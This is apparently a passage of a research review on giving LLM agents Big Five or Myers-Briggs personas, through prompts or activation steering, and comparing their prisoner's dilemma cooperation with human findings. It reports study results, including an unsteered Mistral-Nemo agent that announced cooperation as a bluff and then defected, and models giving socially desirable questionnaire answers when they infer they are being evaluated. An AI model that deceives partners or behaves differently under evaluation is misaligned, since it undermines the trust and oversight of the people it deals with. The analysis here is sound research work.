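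Agreeableness had no detectable relation to how often people broke off mutual cooperation, so errors do not explain this convergence. Proto and colleagues conclude that agreeableness mainly affects unconditional cooperation, the willingness to cooperate before knowing what the partner will do. With experience, people also learn that cooperation pays. In the first five matches, an estimated 59% of the agreeable participants and 44% of the disagreeable ones used a conditional strategy such as tit for tat or grim trigger. In the last five, the shares were 72% and 63%. These estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that disagreeable people learned to cooperate for profit, while agreeable people had been readier to cooperate from the start.

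The evidence for fading has two weaknesses. People in a session influence one another, so the group comparison rests on only four agreeable and four disagreeable sessions. The researchers also left one anomalous session out of the trend. Over the whole experiment, the groups differed by 12 points, as the table shows. But the gap was only about 4 points, well within the margin of error, in a separate comparison that used the same number of matches for each person and adjusted for session size and match length.

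The effects of traits may fade less when the partner is a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots. Cognitive differences predicted how close their play came to the optimum, while non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias toward cooperation. Perhaps this result differs from that of Proto's experiment because people in a group adapt to one another, which can lead people with different personalities to behave alike, whereas a fixed program doesn't adapt.

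### Cautious people and forgiving people

In Proto and colleagues' experiment, conscientious people cooperated less from the first round, although they might seem well suited to sustaining cooperation. The researchers had considered this possible because the questionnaire's conscientiousness scale covers caution as well as dutifulness and self-discipline. Opening with cooperation risks earning 12 points instead of 25, and a cautious person may prefer the safer choice.

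A statistical analysis of the questionnaire answers supported this explanation. The researchers grouped the conscientiousness questions into four factors, and only the one dominated by caution predicted cooperation. The cooperation rate was 34 to 40 percentage points lower for the most cautious participant than for the least cautious. The researchers adjusted for some other characteristics that differed between the groups.

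In the article's abstract, Proto and colleagues call the effects of both personality traits "significant but transitory". The working paper's results support this description less well for conscientiousness. Opening moves became cooperative faster in the low-conscientiousness sessions than in the mixed sessions. In the last five matches, an estimated 20% of the highly conscientious participants were still always defecting, compared with 5% of the less conscientious. But conscientiousness had no clear effect within the mixed sessions. Caution may do most harm when cautious people play each other, because each one's defection confirms the other's fears.

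The pooled human data provide little evidence that personality matters more in repeated games. Thielmann and colleagues expected forgiveness, self-control and related traits to predict cooperation better in repeated social dilemmas than in one-shot ones. Of the nine traits they had enough data to test, only HEXACO agreeableness, which covers patience and forgiveness, showed a significant difference. Its correlation with cooperation was .11 higher in repeated games, after adjustment for group size and payment.

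That result makes sense because forgiveness can restore cooperation after a single defection, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from 4 samples of repeated games and 20 of one-shot games, with a one-tailed *p*-value of .035. Even if none of the nine traits mattered more in repeated games, nine independent tests would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. Thielmann and colleagues found no significant difference for Big Five agreeableness, which had 16 repeated-game samples.

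### What to expect from agents that share a persona

If agents behave like people, a group with an agreeable persona should cooperate more at first than a group with a disagreeable one. Whether the gap then shrinks should depend on the agents' memory. People in Proto's sessions carried what they learned from one partner to the next, but Sakai's agents begin every match with an empty history, so in every match they resemble people playing their first. It is therefore fairest to compare them with the early effect of agreeableness in people, before it fades.

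Agents that remember earlier partners could learn that reciprocating earns more points, which should narrow the gap between agreeable and disagreeable groups. But disagreeable agents might keep defecting even after losing points by doing so, because the program resends the persona prompt before every move, whereas nobody reminds human participants of their personality. If the gap did not narrow over many matches in which cooperation earned more points, the agents would match the direction of the human effect but not its pattern over time.

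The initial gap could also be much larger than 10 points without contradicting the human results. Proto's agreeable groups averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the disagreeable groups about 3.3. Assigning agents scores of 5 and 1 creates a contrast five times as wide.

The prediction for conscientiousness depends on the wording of the prompt. A description that stresses caution should lower cooperation, especially when a lone cooperator loses a lot and the other agents are cautious too. One that stresses keeping promises or finishing tasks might not. A forgiving persona should help most in long matches where agents occasionally defect by mistake.

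The results on intelligence suggest that a group's cooperation may depend less on its persona than on how reliably its agents follow a strategy. They also suggest that how much a player cooperates depends on who else is in the group. Over the first 12 matches, participants in the low-scoring sessions cooperated about 14 points less than those in the mixed sessions. Tests of one agent against a fixed program can't reveal this kind of group effect, which also matters for populations that mix several personas.

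Proto and colleagues did not sort participants by honesty-humility, although it predicts cooperation in one-shot games better than agreeableness does. Their experiment therefore provides no direct benchmark for a group of agents with an honest persona. Such agents might keep cooperating even in short matches where reciprocating brings no advantage, whereas the high-scoring participants mostly did not.

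## What it means to give a model a personality

A person's agreeableness score summarizes how that person already behaves. When a researcher writes the same score into an agent's instructions, the score comes before the behavior and is meant to produce it.

Assigning a trait to a model gives better evidence about cause than measuring the trait in people. Human studies can't rule out that something else about agreeable people, such as their upbringing, makes them cooperate more. If a researcher changes only the persona prompt, then the prompt caused any reliable change in the agent's moves. But the cause could be any part of the prompt, even a single word, and it may not work the way the trait works in people.

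### Ways to assign a persona

Sakai and colleagues used numerical trait scores accompanied by verbal descriptions. All scores within a band get the same description, so the prompts for agreeableness scores of 4.6 and 5 are almost identical. To isolate a trait, they set it to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at the values from the model's own questionnaire answers. All three models scored about 4.25 on agreeableness, which the prompt already describes as "generally cooperative and trusting". Raising the score to 5 changes "generally" to "highly", while lowering it to 1 reverses the description, so larger effects at the low end would be unsurprising.

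Another method is to describe the personality with trait adjectives. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, collected 104 of them, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, and added qualifiers like "a bit" or "extremely" to describe each Big Five trait at nine levels. The models' questionnaire scores followed these levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least .80 in 11 of the 12 models tested.

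Some personas are life stories. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote life stories for 20 Portuguese characters. One is Rui Teixeira, a 35-year-old mechanic who lost out in past business deals and distrusts smooth talkers. Another language model then rated each story on the Big Five personality traits. Such stories are closer to how people describe one another, but they vary age, occupation, money troubles and past betrayals all at once, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one trait.

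Some researchers assign one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, each a combination of four either-or preferences, such as thinking or feeling. The shortest prompt tested in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) was "Respond from an ISFP perspective", which leaves the model to rely on what it has learned about that type. *NetworkGames* instead lists five characteristics for each type. An INTJ, for example, is independent, strategic, rational, perfectionist and obsessed with efficiency. Many psychologists doubt the validity of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, as Besta and colleagues acknowledge, and the human results for agreeableness and honesty-humility don't transfer directly to its types.

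All these methods put words in the prompt. Activation steering instead changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on as the model processes text. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) applied it to Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*.

1. They took a set of neutral, unfinished prompts and made two versions of each. One version began by stating that the model's personality was 100% the trait in question, the other that it was 0%.
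2. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the activations at each layer and subtracted one set from the other.
3. For each layer, they calculated the first principal component of these differences, the single direction that captures the most variation among them.
4. During the game, they added this direction, multiplied by 3.5, to the activations of the middle layers each time the model generated a token (a word or part of one).

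Adding 3.5*v* to an activation *h*, where *v* is the direction for the trait, strengthens the trait, and subtracting 3.5*v* weakens it. The agent's prompt contains no persona description during the game, but the direction comes from prompts that name the trait, so it depends on what the model has learned to associate with that name.

Steering can also damage a model. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) compared two steering methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. The simpler one averages the activation differences between contrasting examples. When the researchers used it to steer extraversion or conscientiousness, about 20% of questionnaire items had no usable answer. When they used it to steer neuroticism, the model produced almost nothing meaningful. Their own method, which uses a second network called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into narrower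 features and steers a single feature, did almost no such damage. A steered agent that stops cooperating may therefore have become less coherent rather than less agreeable, and researchers need to check for this.

Researchers can also train a model on examples of the desired personality. Handa, Wu and colleagues compared training, prompting and steering in two small models in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*. Training matched the intended trait most closely but made the models worse at other tasks, while prompting matched it well with little loss on those tasks. Agreeableness was the hardest trait to change by prompting, which is a problem for research on cooperation.

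### Questionnaire answers and behavior

Researchers often check whether an agent has adopted its persona by giving it a personality questionnaire. This can be close to circular. Besta and colleagues, for example, included with each question four examples that matched the intended type's views. Answering in character after reading such examples does not show that an agent will act in character in a game.

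Serapio-García and colleagues made a more careful case for questionnaires. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests, using 1,250 combinations of varied instructions and short biographies. In the best models, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. Agreeable profiles also scored low on aggression, as agreeable people do. Models not trained to follow instructions mostly failed these checks.

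These results show that the answers are coherent, but the related tests were also questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behavior in 12 instruction-trained models. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, two forms of honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to switch to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from human research, compared with 50% expected by chance.

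Giving the models an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but changed their sycophancy little and inconsistently. A persona emphasizing self-regulation didn't reliably change risk-taking. None of the tasks was an economic game, so the study doesn't show that personas leave cooperation unchanged, but it does show that questionnaire answers aren't enough to establish that a persona changes cooperation.

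One explanation is that the Big Five traits are too broad to predict specific behavior. In people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behavior, while the stated intention to perform it correlates at about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward each task in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a follow-up by largely the same team. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at .40 on average across three tasks. This average excludes implicit bias, where the relation reversed. The best Big Five correlations were .06 to .07, indistinguishable from zero.

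Much of the improvement depended on the shared conversation. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from .67 to .53. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across tasks. Giving the models character descriptions made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link to behavior in any model that had lost it. So if an agent fills in a questionnaire and then plays a game in the same conversation, its answers may influence its moves.

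Among people, Big Five agreeableness correlates at only .07 with cooperation in social dilemmas, which makes the models' Big Five figures look less damning. The tasks differ, but part of the gap may reflect how little broad traits predict anyone's behavior.

Poorly chosen questions don't seem to explain the whole gap between self-report and behavior, however. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, and the questionnaire answers of 25 models still predicted their behavior poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from how models differ from one another rather than from human personality research. Self-report agreed with behavior for only one of these traits, verbosity.

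Defenders of personality measurement reply that a trait can still affect what a model does. Serapio-García and colleagues found that assigned traits also appeared in social media posts the models wrote. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that steering agreeableness improved a model's handling of anger and ethical problems but slightly weakened its ability to act for itself, a trade-off also known from human research. Model size may also matter. In Han's study, the small models matched human expectations no better than chance, while the largest Qwen model matched them 82% of the time.

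These replies are reasonable, but they don't justify inferring how an agent will play a game from its questionnaire answers. Giving up points to a partner is further from the persona prompt's instructions than writing a post in character is. To find out whether an agreeable persona makes an agent cooperate, researchers have to measure the agent's moves.

### Five tests of replication

The claim that agreeable agents cooperate more, as agreeable people do, can mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others. The table lists five tests and gives the human result for each.

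| Test | Human result | What agents would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Agreeable and honest people cooperate somewhat more | The assigned trait raises cooperation |
| Similar size | Correlations in social dilemmas are .07 for Big Five agreeableness and .18 for honesty-humility | A change near the one these correlations predict |
| Specificity | Extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism have almost no effect across games | Assigning these traits changes little |
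| Same pattern across games | Honesty-humility matters most for dictators and hardly at all for ultimatum responders | Strong and weak effects in the same roles |
| Same course over repeated play | Agreeable groups start out more cooperative, and the gap then narrows | An early gap that shrinks as agents learn that cooperation pays |

The easiest test for a persona is whether it changes behavior in the same direction as the human trait, because a prompt that asks for cooperation should usually produce some. Matching the size of the human effect is harder. An effect several times larger than the human one shows that the persona strongly influences the model's behavior, but not that it works like the human trait.

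Testing for specificity helps rule out that any flattering description makes an agent nicer. In repeated games, a conscientious persona that stresses caution could pass this test and still lower cooperation, as caution seems to have done in Proto and colleagues' experiment.

The pattern across games is harder for an agent to produce by following an instruction. If an honest persona made an agent more generous as a dictator and equally more willing to accept low offers as a responder, the changes would match the expected direction but not the expected pattern across games. Researchers can test how behavior changes over repeated play only with agents that remember earlier partners.

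### Four threats to the comparison

An agent may pass some of these tests for the wrong reason, or fail them because of the design.

The persona prompt may name the behavior that the game measures. The word "cooperative" overlaps with the move "Cooperate", and Sakai's prompt describes an agreeableness of 1 as "strongly prioritizing self-interest". Serapio-García's adjectives for agreeableness include "cooperative" and "uncooperative". Life stories have the same problem. One of Leon's characters refuses to exploit anyone, even when refusing leaves him worse off. Another is unemployed and in debt and needs every point he can get, and points are the currency of the game.

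This may help explain why agreeableness had little effect on sycophancy in Han's study but a large one on cooperation in Sakai's. The word "agreeable" points less directly to an answer in a moral dilemma than to cooperation in a game. This is a conjecture, since the studies also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would describe how the character behaves at work or with neighbors and give the moves neutral labels such as "J" and "K". Activation steering removes the description from the prompt but not the association between the trait and cooperation.

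The model may also recognize the game. Ong and colleagues tell the agent that it is playing an "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma". Sakai's prompt leaves out the name but uses the textbook payoffs and labels. According to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), the solutions to such famous games appear thousands of times in training text, and a model can recall the answer from the game's name. Before extra training, the models in that study solved only 2% of unfamiliar games with five to seven moves per player. Larger games are also harder, though, so this figure doesn't isolate the role of memory.

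*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues the opposite. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models met opponents they could not have seen in training, played in distinct styles and explained how they were adapting. This is good evidence that they did more than repeat a fixed sequence of moves, but weaker evidence that they weren't recalling a known strategy, because a model that had recalled tit for tat would also adapt to its opponents.

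Researchers can test directly whether a model recognises a game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses four versions of each game: the standard one, one with a different story and labels but the same payoffs, one that also changes the numbers, and one whose payoffs reward the opposite of the familiar human result. In the last version of the repeated dilemma, for example, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. A model should change its play there if it responds to the payoffs, but not if it follows a remembered script. The researchers also ask the model, outside the game, to name what it is playing.

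Recognizing the game does not necessarily spoil a comparison between two personas, since both agents recognize it. The problem is more serious if the model also recalls that agreeable people cooperate more and acts out that finding. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites a related effect in questionnaires, where Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that they were being evaluated.

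Sample size is a separate problem. Repeated runs use the same model and often the same prompt, whereas each human participant brings a different history. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that treating runs as independent participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the results look too precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting distinct prompts, or clusters of runs, instead.

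Suppose that 10% of the variation in cooperation comes from the wording of the persona prompt. A standard formula for clustered samples then counts 100 runs of one wording as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9, independent observations of agreeable personas in general. More runs would hardly help, because even infinitely many would count as only 10. A researcher would learn more by writing 20 descriptions of an agreeable character and running each one five times.

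Sakai and colleagues note that the models' questionnaire scores varied much less than people's, but the two figures measure different kinds of variation. The models' standard deviations, 0.13 to 0.32 for agreeableness, come from asking each model the same questions 20 times, while the human figure of 0.72 comes from different people. The low spread shows that each model answers consistently. Showing that a model's personality is more stable than a person's would require testing the same person repeatedly.

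### Converting the human correlation

The last threat is that researchers often assign scores outside the normal human range. In the human data that Sakai and colleagues cite, agreeableness has a mean of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.72. A score of 1 is therefore 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, and a score of 5 is 1.9 above it. If scores were normally distributed, about one person in 9,000 would score as low as 1, and about 3% would score as high as 5.

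A rough conversion allows for this wider range. If half of all choices are cooperative, the standard deviation of a single choice is 0.5. The change in cooperation that a correlation *r* predicts is then

*r* × 0.5 × (change in score)/0.72.

Going from 1 to 5 is a change of 4 points, or 5.6 standard deviations. With the human correlation of .07 for social dilemmas, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.5 × 5.6, or roughly 19 percentage points. This figure is an illustration rather than a finding about humans, because it assumes the effect is linear even at scores that almost nobody has.

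Other human estimates give different benchmarks.

| Human correlation | Source of the estimate | Predicted change from score 1 to score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | Prisoner's dilemma | 14 points |
| .07 | All social dilemmas | 19 points |
| .13 | First round of Proto's repeated game | 36 points |
| .21 | Top of the usual range across experiments | 58 points |

A 20-point change in an agent study would be in line with the human average, and a 40-point change could still fit some human experiments. A change of 80 or 90 points would exceed all of these estimates. The human benchmark is also smaller when nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects. If 90% of choices are cooperative, a correlation of .07 predicts a change of only about 12 points.

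Percentage points are a better basis for comparison than correlations, because a correlation depends on how widely the trait varies. Suppose half the agents score 1 on agreeableness and half score 5, and their cooperation rates differ by exactly the predicted 19 points. The correlation among the agents would be about .19, nearly three times the human correlation of .07, even though each point of agreeableness has the same effect in agents and humans.

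By the same conversion, raising agreeableness from Sakai's typical starting score of about 4.25 to 5 should add 3 or 4 points of cooperation, and lowering it to 1 should remove about 16. Activation steering can't be converted this way, because a multiplier of 3.5 doesn't correspond to any number of human standard deviations. Researchers could give the steered model a questionnaire to find an equivalent score, but such self-reports predict behavior poorly.

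Assigning ordinary scores would avoid most of this extrapolation. Scores one standard deviation below and above the human mean are about 2.9 and 4.4. Sakai's prompt describes an agent with the lower score as balancing cooperation with self-advocacy, and one with the higher score as "generally cooperative and trusting". The human correlation of .07 predicts that their cooperation rates would differ by 7 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 800 independent choices per persona. This would be a large experiment with people but a cheap one with agents, provided that the researchers also vary the wording.

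## Agreeable and disagreeable agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Sakai and colleagues raised agents' agreeableness scores from 1 to 5 in three OpenAI models. Cooperation increased by far more than the roughly 19 percentage points expected if agreeableness affected agents as much as it affects people. In GPT-4o and GPT-5, agents with a score of 1 never cooperated, even with a program that cooperated in every round.

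### Telling a model its own scores

The table shows the three models' own average scores on the Big Five questionnaire, beside those of a human sample.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
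| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The models score about 0.8 human standard deviations above the human average on agreeableness and 1.1 to 1.2 below it on neuroticism. Sakai and colleagues suspect this is because the training text favors socially desirable answers.

All three models cooperated more when these scores were added to their prompts, which suggests that the scores did not describe how the models already played. For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, the increase was against the always-defect and random programs. Neither program responds to what the agent does, so the extra cooperation did not make them cooperate more, and the agents' payoffs fell.

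GPT-5 changed differently. Without the scores, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when its partner could no longer respond. With the scores, it cooperated in nearly 100% of rounds with the three cooperative programs, so it must have mostly stopped defecting at the end. Its cooperation hardly changed with always defect and rose only modestly with the random program.

Sakai and colleagues' prompt also put each score into words, so it described these agents as cooperative and trusting. This description changed the models' play even though it matched their questionnaire answers.

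### Changing one trait at a time

The prompt describes all five traits at once, so this comparison can't show which description matters. Sakai and colleagues therefore also changed the traits one at a time.

Lowering agreeableness had by far the largest effect. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with every program, and the two later models stopped cooperating altogether. Raising agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect, partly because the models already cooperated so much with the cooperative programs. GPT-4o again cooperated more with the always-defect and random programs. GPT-5 did too, but the increase was smaller.

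The other traits mattered much less. An introverted GPT-3.5-turbo agent cooperated less, mainly with the always-defect and random programs. Low conscientiousness reduced cooperation with the always-defect program in GPT-3.5-turbo but increased it in GPT-4o. In GPT-5, nearly every trait change had a statistically significant effect on play against most programs, but with 100 matches per condition, even small differences reach significance.

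Sakai and colleagues argue that the agents were not simply matching the word "cooperative" in the prompt to the move "Cooperate", because then they would have cooperated equally with every partner. This argument is reasonable for the agreeable personas, which did treat defectors differently. It doesn't apply to the disagreeable personas in GPT-4o and GPT-5, which made the same move every time with every partner, as they would if they were simply matching words to moves.

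They also conclude that the models showed no clearly exploitative behavior, and suggest that safety training may discourage it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own results, because an agent that never cooperates with a partner that always cooperates earns 50 points while the partner earns nothing.

The choice of opponents also makes such an agent look successful. If the random program cooperates half the time, an agent that never cooperates would score on average 50 points against always cooperate, 30 against the random program, 14 each against tit for tat and grim trigger, and 10 against always defect. Its average is about 24 points per match, the same as for an agent that plays tit for tat, while an agent that always cooperates averages 21. The disagreeable agent would do much worse if more opponents reciprocated and fewer always cooperated.

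### Steering activations toward agreeableness

Sakai's prompt describes an agreeable character in words that come close to naming cooperation as the move. Ong and colleagues avoided this by adding a direction for each trait to the activations of Mistral-Nemo. Their agents tried to minimize years in prison. In each round, each agent served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the cooperator served five. The temptation to defect was the same as in Sakai's game, with a *K* index of 0.4.

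In the first experiment, the agent played ten rounds against simple programs, and Ong and colleagues calculated four rates.

| Rate | How often the agent... | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking | defects after the partner has cooperated | Always cooperate |
| Exploitability | cooperates although the partner defects | Always defect |
| Forgiveness | cooperates once the partner has returned to cooperation after defecting | Random |
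| Retaliation | defects in response to a defection | Random |

For comparison, the next table gives the same rates for the four standard strategies. Its last two rows give the model's medians.

| Player | Troublemaking | Exploitability | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 0 | about 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | about 0 | 0 | 1 |
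| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, unsteered | above 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Nemo, steered toward agreeableness | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without steering, the model never forgave and always retaliated, like the grim trigger strategy, but it also sometimes defected against a partner that had only cooperated. In one sample response, it noted that both players had cooperated in the first round, considered the worst case for the next, and chose to defect.

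Steering the model toward agreeableness made it play somewhere between tit for tat and always cooperate. It still reacted to its partner, cooperating after about three quarters of the random program's defections but in less than half of the rounds against a partner that always defected.

Steering away from agreeableness could have little measurable effect on this model because its median exploitability and forgiveness were already zero and its median retaliation was already at the maximum. Sakai's models, by contrast, started with high cooperation, which left little room for an increase, and the low scores had the larger effect there. A persona's apparent strength therefore depends partly on the model's default cooperation rate.

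*Persona Vectors in Games* gives a reason to measure forgiveness by an agent's moves, as Ong and colleagues did, rather than by what it writes. In that study, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B toward forgiveness and had another language model rate how forgiving its replies were. The ratings rose in every game, but the steered agent made less forgiving choices in a trust game with a partner who had earlier betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 of a possible $100. Its choices also became less forgiving in games about costly punishment and choosing a partner.

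### Announcing one move and making another

In Ong's second experiment, the players told each other what they would play before each round. The partner, a program, announced a randomly chosen move. The agent then announced "cooperate" or "defect" and chose its move, and the partner could play a different move from the one it had announced. Ong and colleagues counted it as a lie whenever the agent's move differed from its announcement.

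The partner followed one of two rules. The "altruistic" partner always ended up making the move that the agent had announced, so an agent that announced cooperation and then defected went free, while one that announced cooperation and then cooperated served a year. The "selfish" partner always ended up defecting, whatever the agent announced. Lying to that partner gained nothing, because an agent that defected served three years whether or not it had lied.

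The unsteered model had a median lying rate of 0.70. In a sample response, it planned to announce cooperation as a bluff and then defect. Steering toward agreeableness reduced the rate to 0.00 with the altruistic partner and 0.10 with the selfish one. Steering toward conscientiousness reduced it to 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. The partner's rule made little difference, although only one rule rewarded lying.

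The lying rate can't establish Ong and colleagues' conclusion that both traits promote honesty, because it depends on how often the agent cooperates. An agent that announces cooperation in every round lies each time it defects, so its lying rate falls whenever it defects less, even if it is just as willing to deceive. A better test would measure how often the agent announced its defection in the rounds where it defected.

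There is some evidence that a model can become more exploitative without becoming more deceptive. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered a model toward the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Its answers to a set of scenarios became more exploitative, grandiose and aggressive, but it remained just as unwilling to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a defect from a car buyer. Only these two scenarios measured deception, and the model was describing what it would do rather than acting. The result is suggestive at most, but it is a reason not to infer honesty from cooperation.

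### Good for the pair, bad for the agent

In the last experiment, Ong and colleagues steered both players. Two agreeable agents together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered ones. Over ten rounds, two players serve 20 years in total if they always cooperate and 60 if they always defect. Since no pair can serve fewer than 20, the unsteered pair must have served at least 50, close to the worst possible result. The reduction therefore depends as much on the unsteered agents as on the agreeable ones, because a pair that already cooperated in most rounds could not have improved nearly as much.

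Agreeable and conscientious agents also did worst individually. Ong and colleagues measured individual success as the difference between a player's years and the partner's, so this result concerns agents whose partners cooperated less than they did. If both players defect in all ten rounds, each serves 30 years. If one of them cooperates in four of those rounds instead, it serves 38 years and its partner serves 18.

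Sakai and colleagues' GPT-4o agents had the same problem. The persona with an agreeableness of 5 earned the lowest average payoff of any persona. It cooperated most with the always-defect and random programs, neither of which could reciprocate.

GPT-5 lost less because it mostly withheld cooperation from defectors, even with an agreeableness of 5. Sakai and colleagues attribute this to better strategic reasoning in later models. But they ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, so its restraint probably comes more from training than from deliberation during the match. They found that more reasoning left its average questionnaire scores nearly unchanged, but those scores are weak evidence of how it plays. They also mention earlier findings that models act more selfishly when they reason explicitly. With normal reasoning, GPT-5 might resist exploitation even better, or might return to defecting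 in the last round despite its persona.

Being exploitable harms an agent only if its partners take advantage of it, and people in *Words or Deeds?* mostly did not. They cooperated with the agreeable agent in 72.2% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 56.0%, the only significant difference between any two agents. How often an agent cooperated doesn't fully explain how people treated it, because the neurotic agent cooperated least (67.5%) and people still cooperated with it in 65.1% of rounds. A friendly manner may make people less likely to exploit an agent that cooperates readily. But the 42 participants played for low stakes, and a person gained only one point by defecting against a cooperator.

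### Earlier experiments with altruistic and selfish personas

Researchers tested persona prompts in the prisoner's dilemma before anyone assigned agents Big Five scores. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) wrote 15 short persona descriptions for GPT-3.5-turbo, three for each of five groups. The altruistic group included "a selfless philanthropist" and a compassionate social worker, while the selfish group included a cunning strategist and a shrewd businessperson. The prompt presented the game as a choice between two investment projects with neutral labels, so no description named a move.

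The agents played six rounds with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0, against partners that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit for tat, starting with either cooperation or defection. Averaged over all partners, agents described as agreeable cooperated more often than those described as disagreeable.

| Persona | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control | 56% |
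| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

The range is much smaller than in Sakai's later models. Phelps and Russell expected altruistic agents to cooperate with everyone and cooperative ones to act like tit for tat. The cooperative agents did respond to their partners, but they cooperated about as much with a constant defector as with a tit-for-tat player that opened with a defection. Only the tit-for-tat player returns cooperation in the next round, so these agents didn't distinguish a partner worth forgiving from one that was exploiting them.

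Altruistic agents became more exploitable in a later release of GPT-3.5-turbo. With the two earlier versions, they cooperated less with uncooperative partners, but with the November 2023 version they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. So newer versions have not always resisted exploitation better, although Sakai's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 might suggest a steady improvement.

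Phelps and Russell also varied details that should not matter, such as the labels of the projects, the pronoun for the partner and whether the text was in capitals. They used a statistical model to separate the variation between prompts within a group from the effect of the group. They estimated that a prompt one standard deviation above its group's average would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to about 73%. This increase is nearly as large as the 26-point gap between the altruistic and selfish groups. Researchers who test only one wording per persona could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of personality.

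### The same direction, but a much larger effect

Agreeableness increased cooperation in both Sakai's and Ong's experiments, as it does in people. Studies with Myers-Briggs types found a similar pattern for the feeling type, the closest counterpart to high agreeableness. The table compares the size of the effect across studies. Its first row covers GPT-4o and GPT-5 against the three cooperative programs.

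| Study | Contrast | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Agreeableness 1 and 5 | 0% and nearly 100% |
| *NetworkGames* | Thinking and feeling types | 22% and 76% |
| Besta and colleagues | Thinking and feeling types | about 10% and 50% |
| Phelps and Russell | Selfish and altruistic personas | 41% and 67% |

Sakai's difference of nearly 100 points is about five times the 19 points predicted from the human correlation, and well above the 58 points predicted from the highest plausible correlation. Repetition can enlarge a small difference between players, because a reciprocating partner answers one defection with another. This does not explain why the disagreeable agents also failed to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates.

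The effect is also large when agents have a more natural spread of scores, so extreme scores can't be the whole explanation. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) gave 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents trait scores drawn from a bell curve around the human average. The agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. When they could remember one previous encounter with each neighbor, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at .55, compared with .05 for humans in the prisoner's dilemma.

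Each agent's cooperation rate covers up to 500 moves, so it is less noisy than the single decision in most human studies, but this explains little of the gap. The trait scale is a more serious source of uncertainty. Hishiki and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.66 may produce a much stronger trait in the model than a person one standard deviation above average would have.

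This study also helps with the problem of prompts that name the behavior. The agents received only the names of the traits, their scores and a note that 0.5 is the human average. So agreeableness can have a large effect on cooperation even when the prompt doesn't call the agents cooperative or competitive, although the model may have learned from its training text that agreeable people cooperate.

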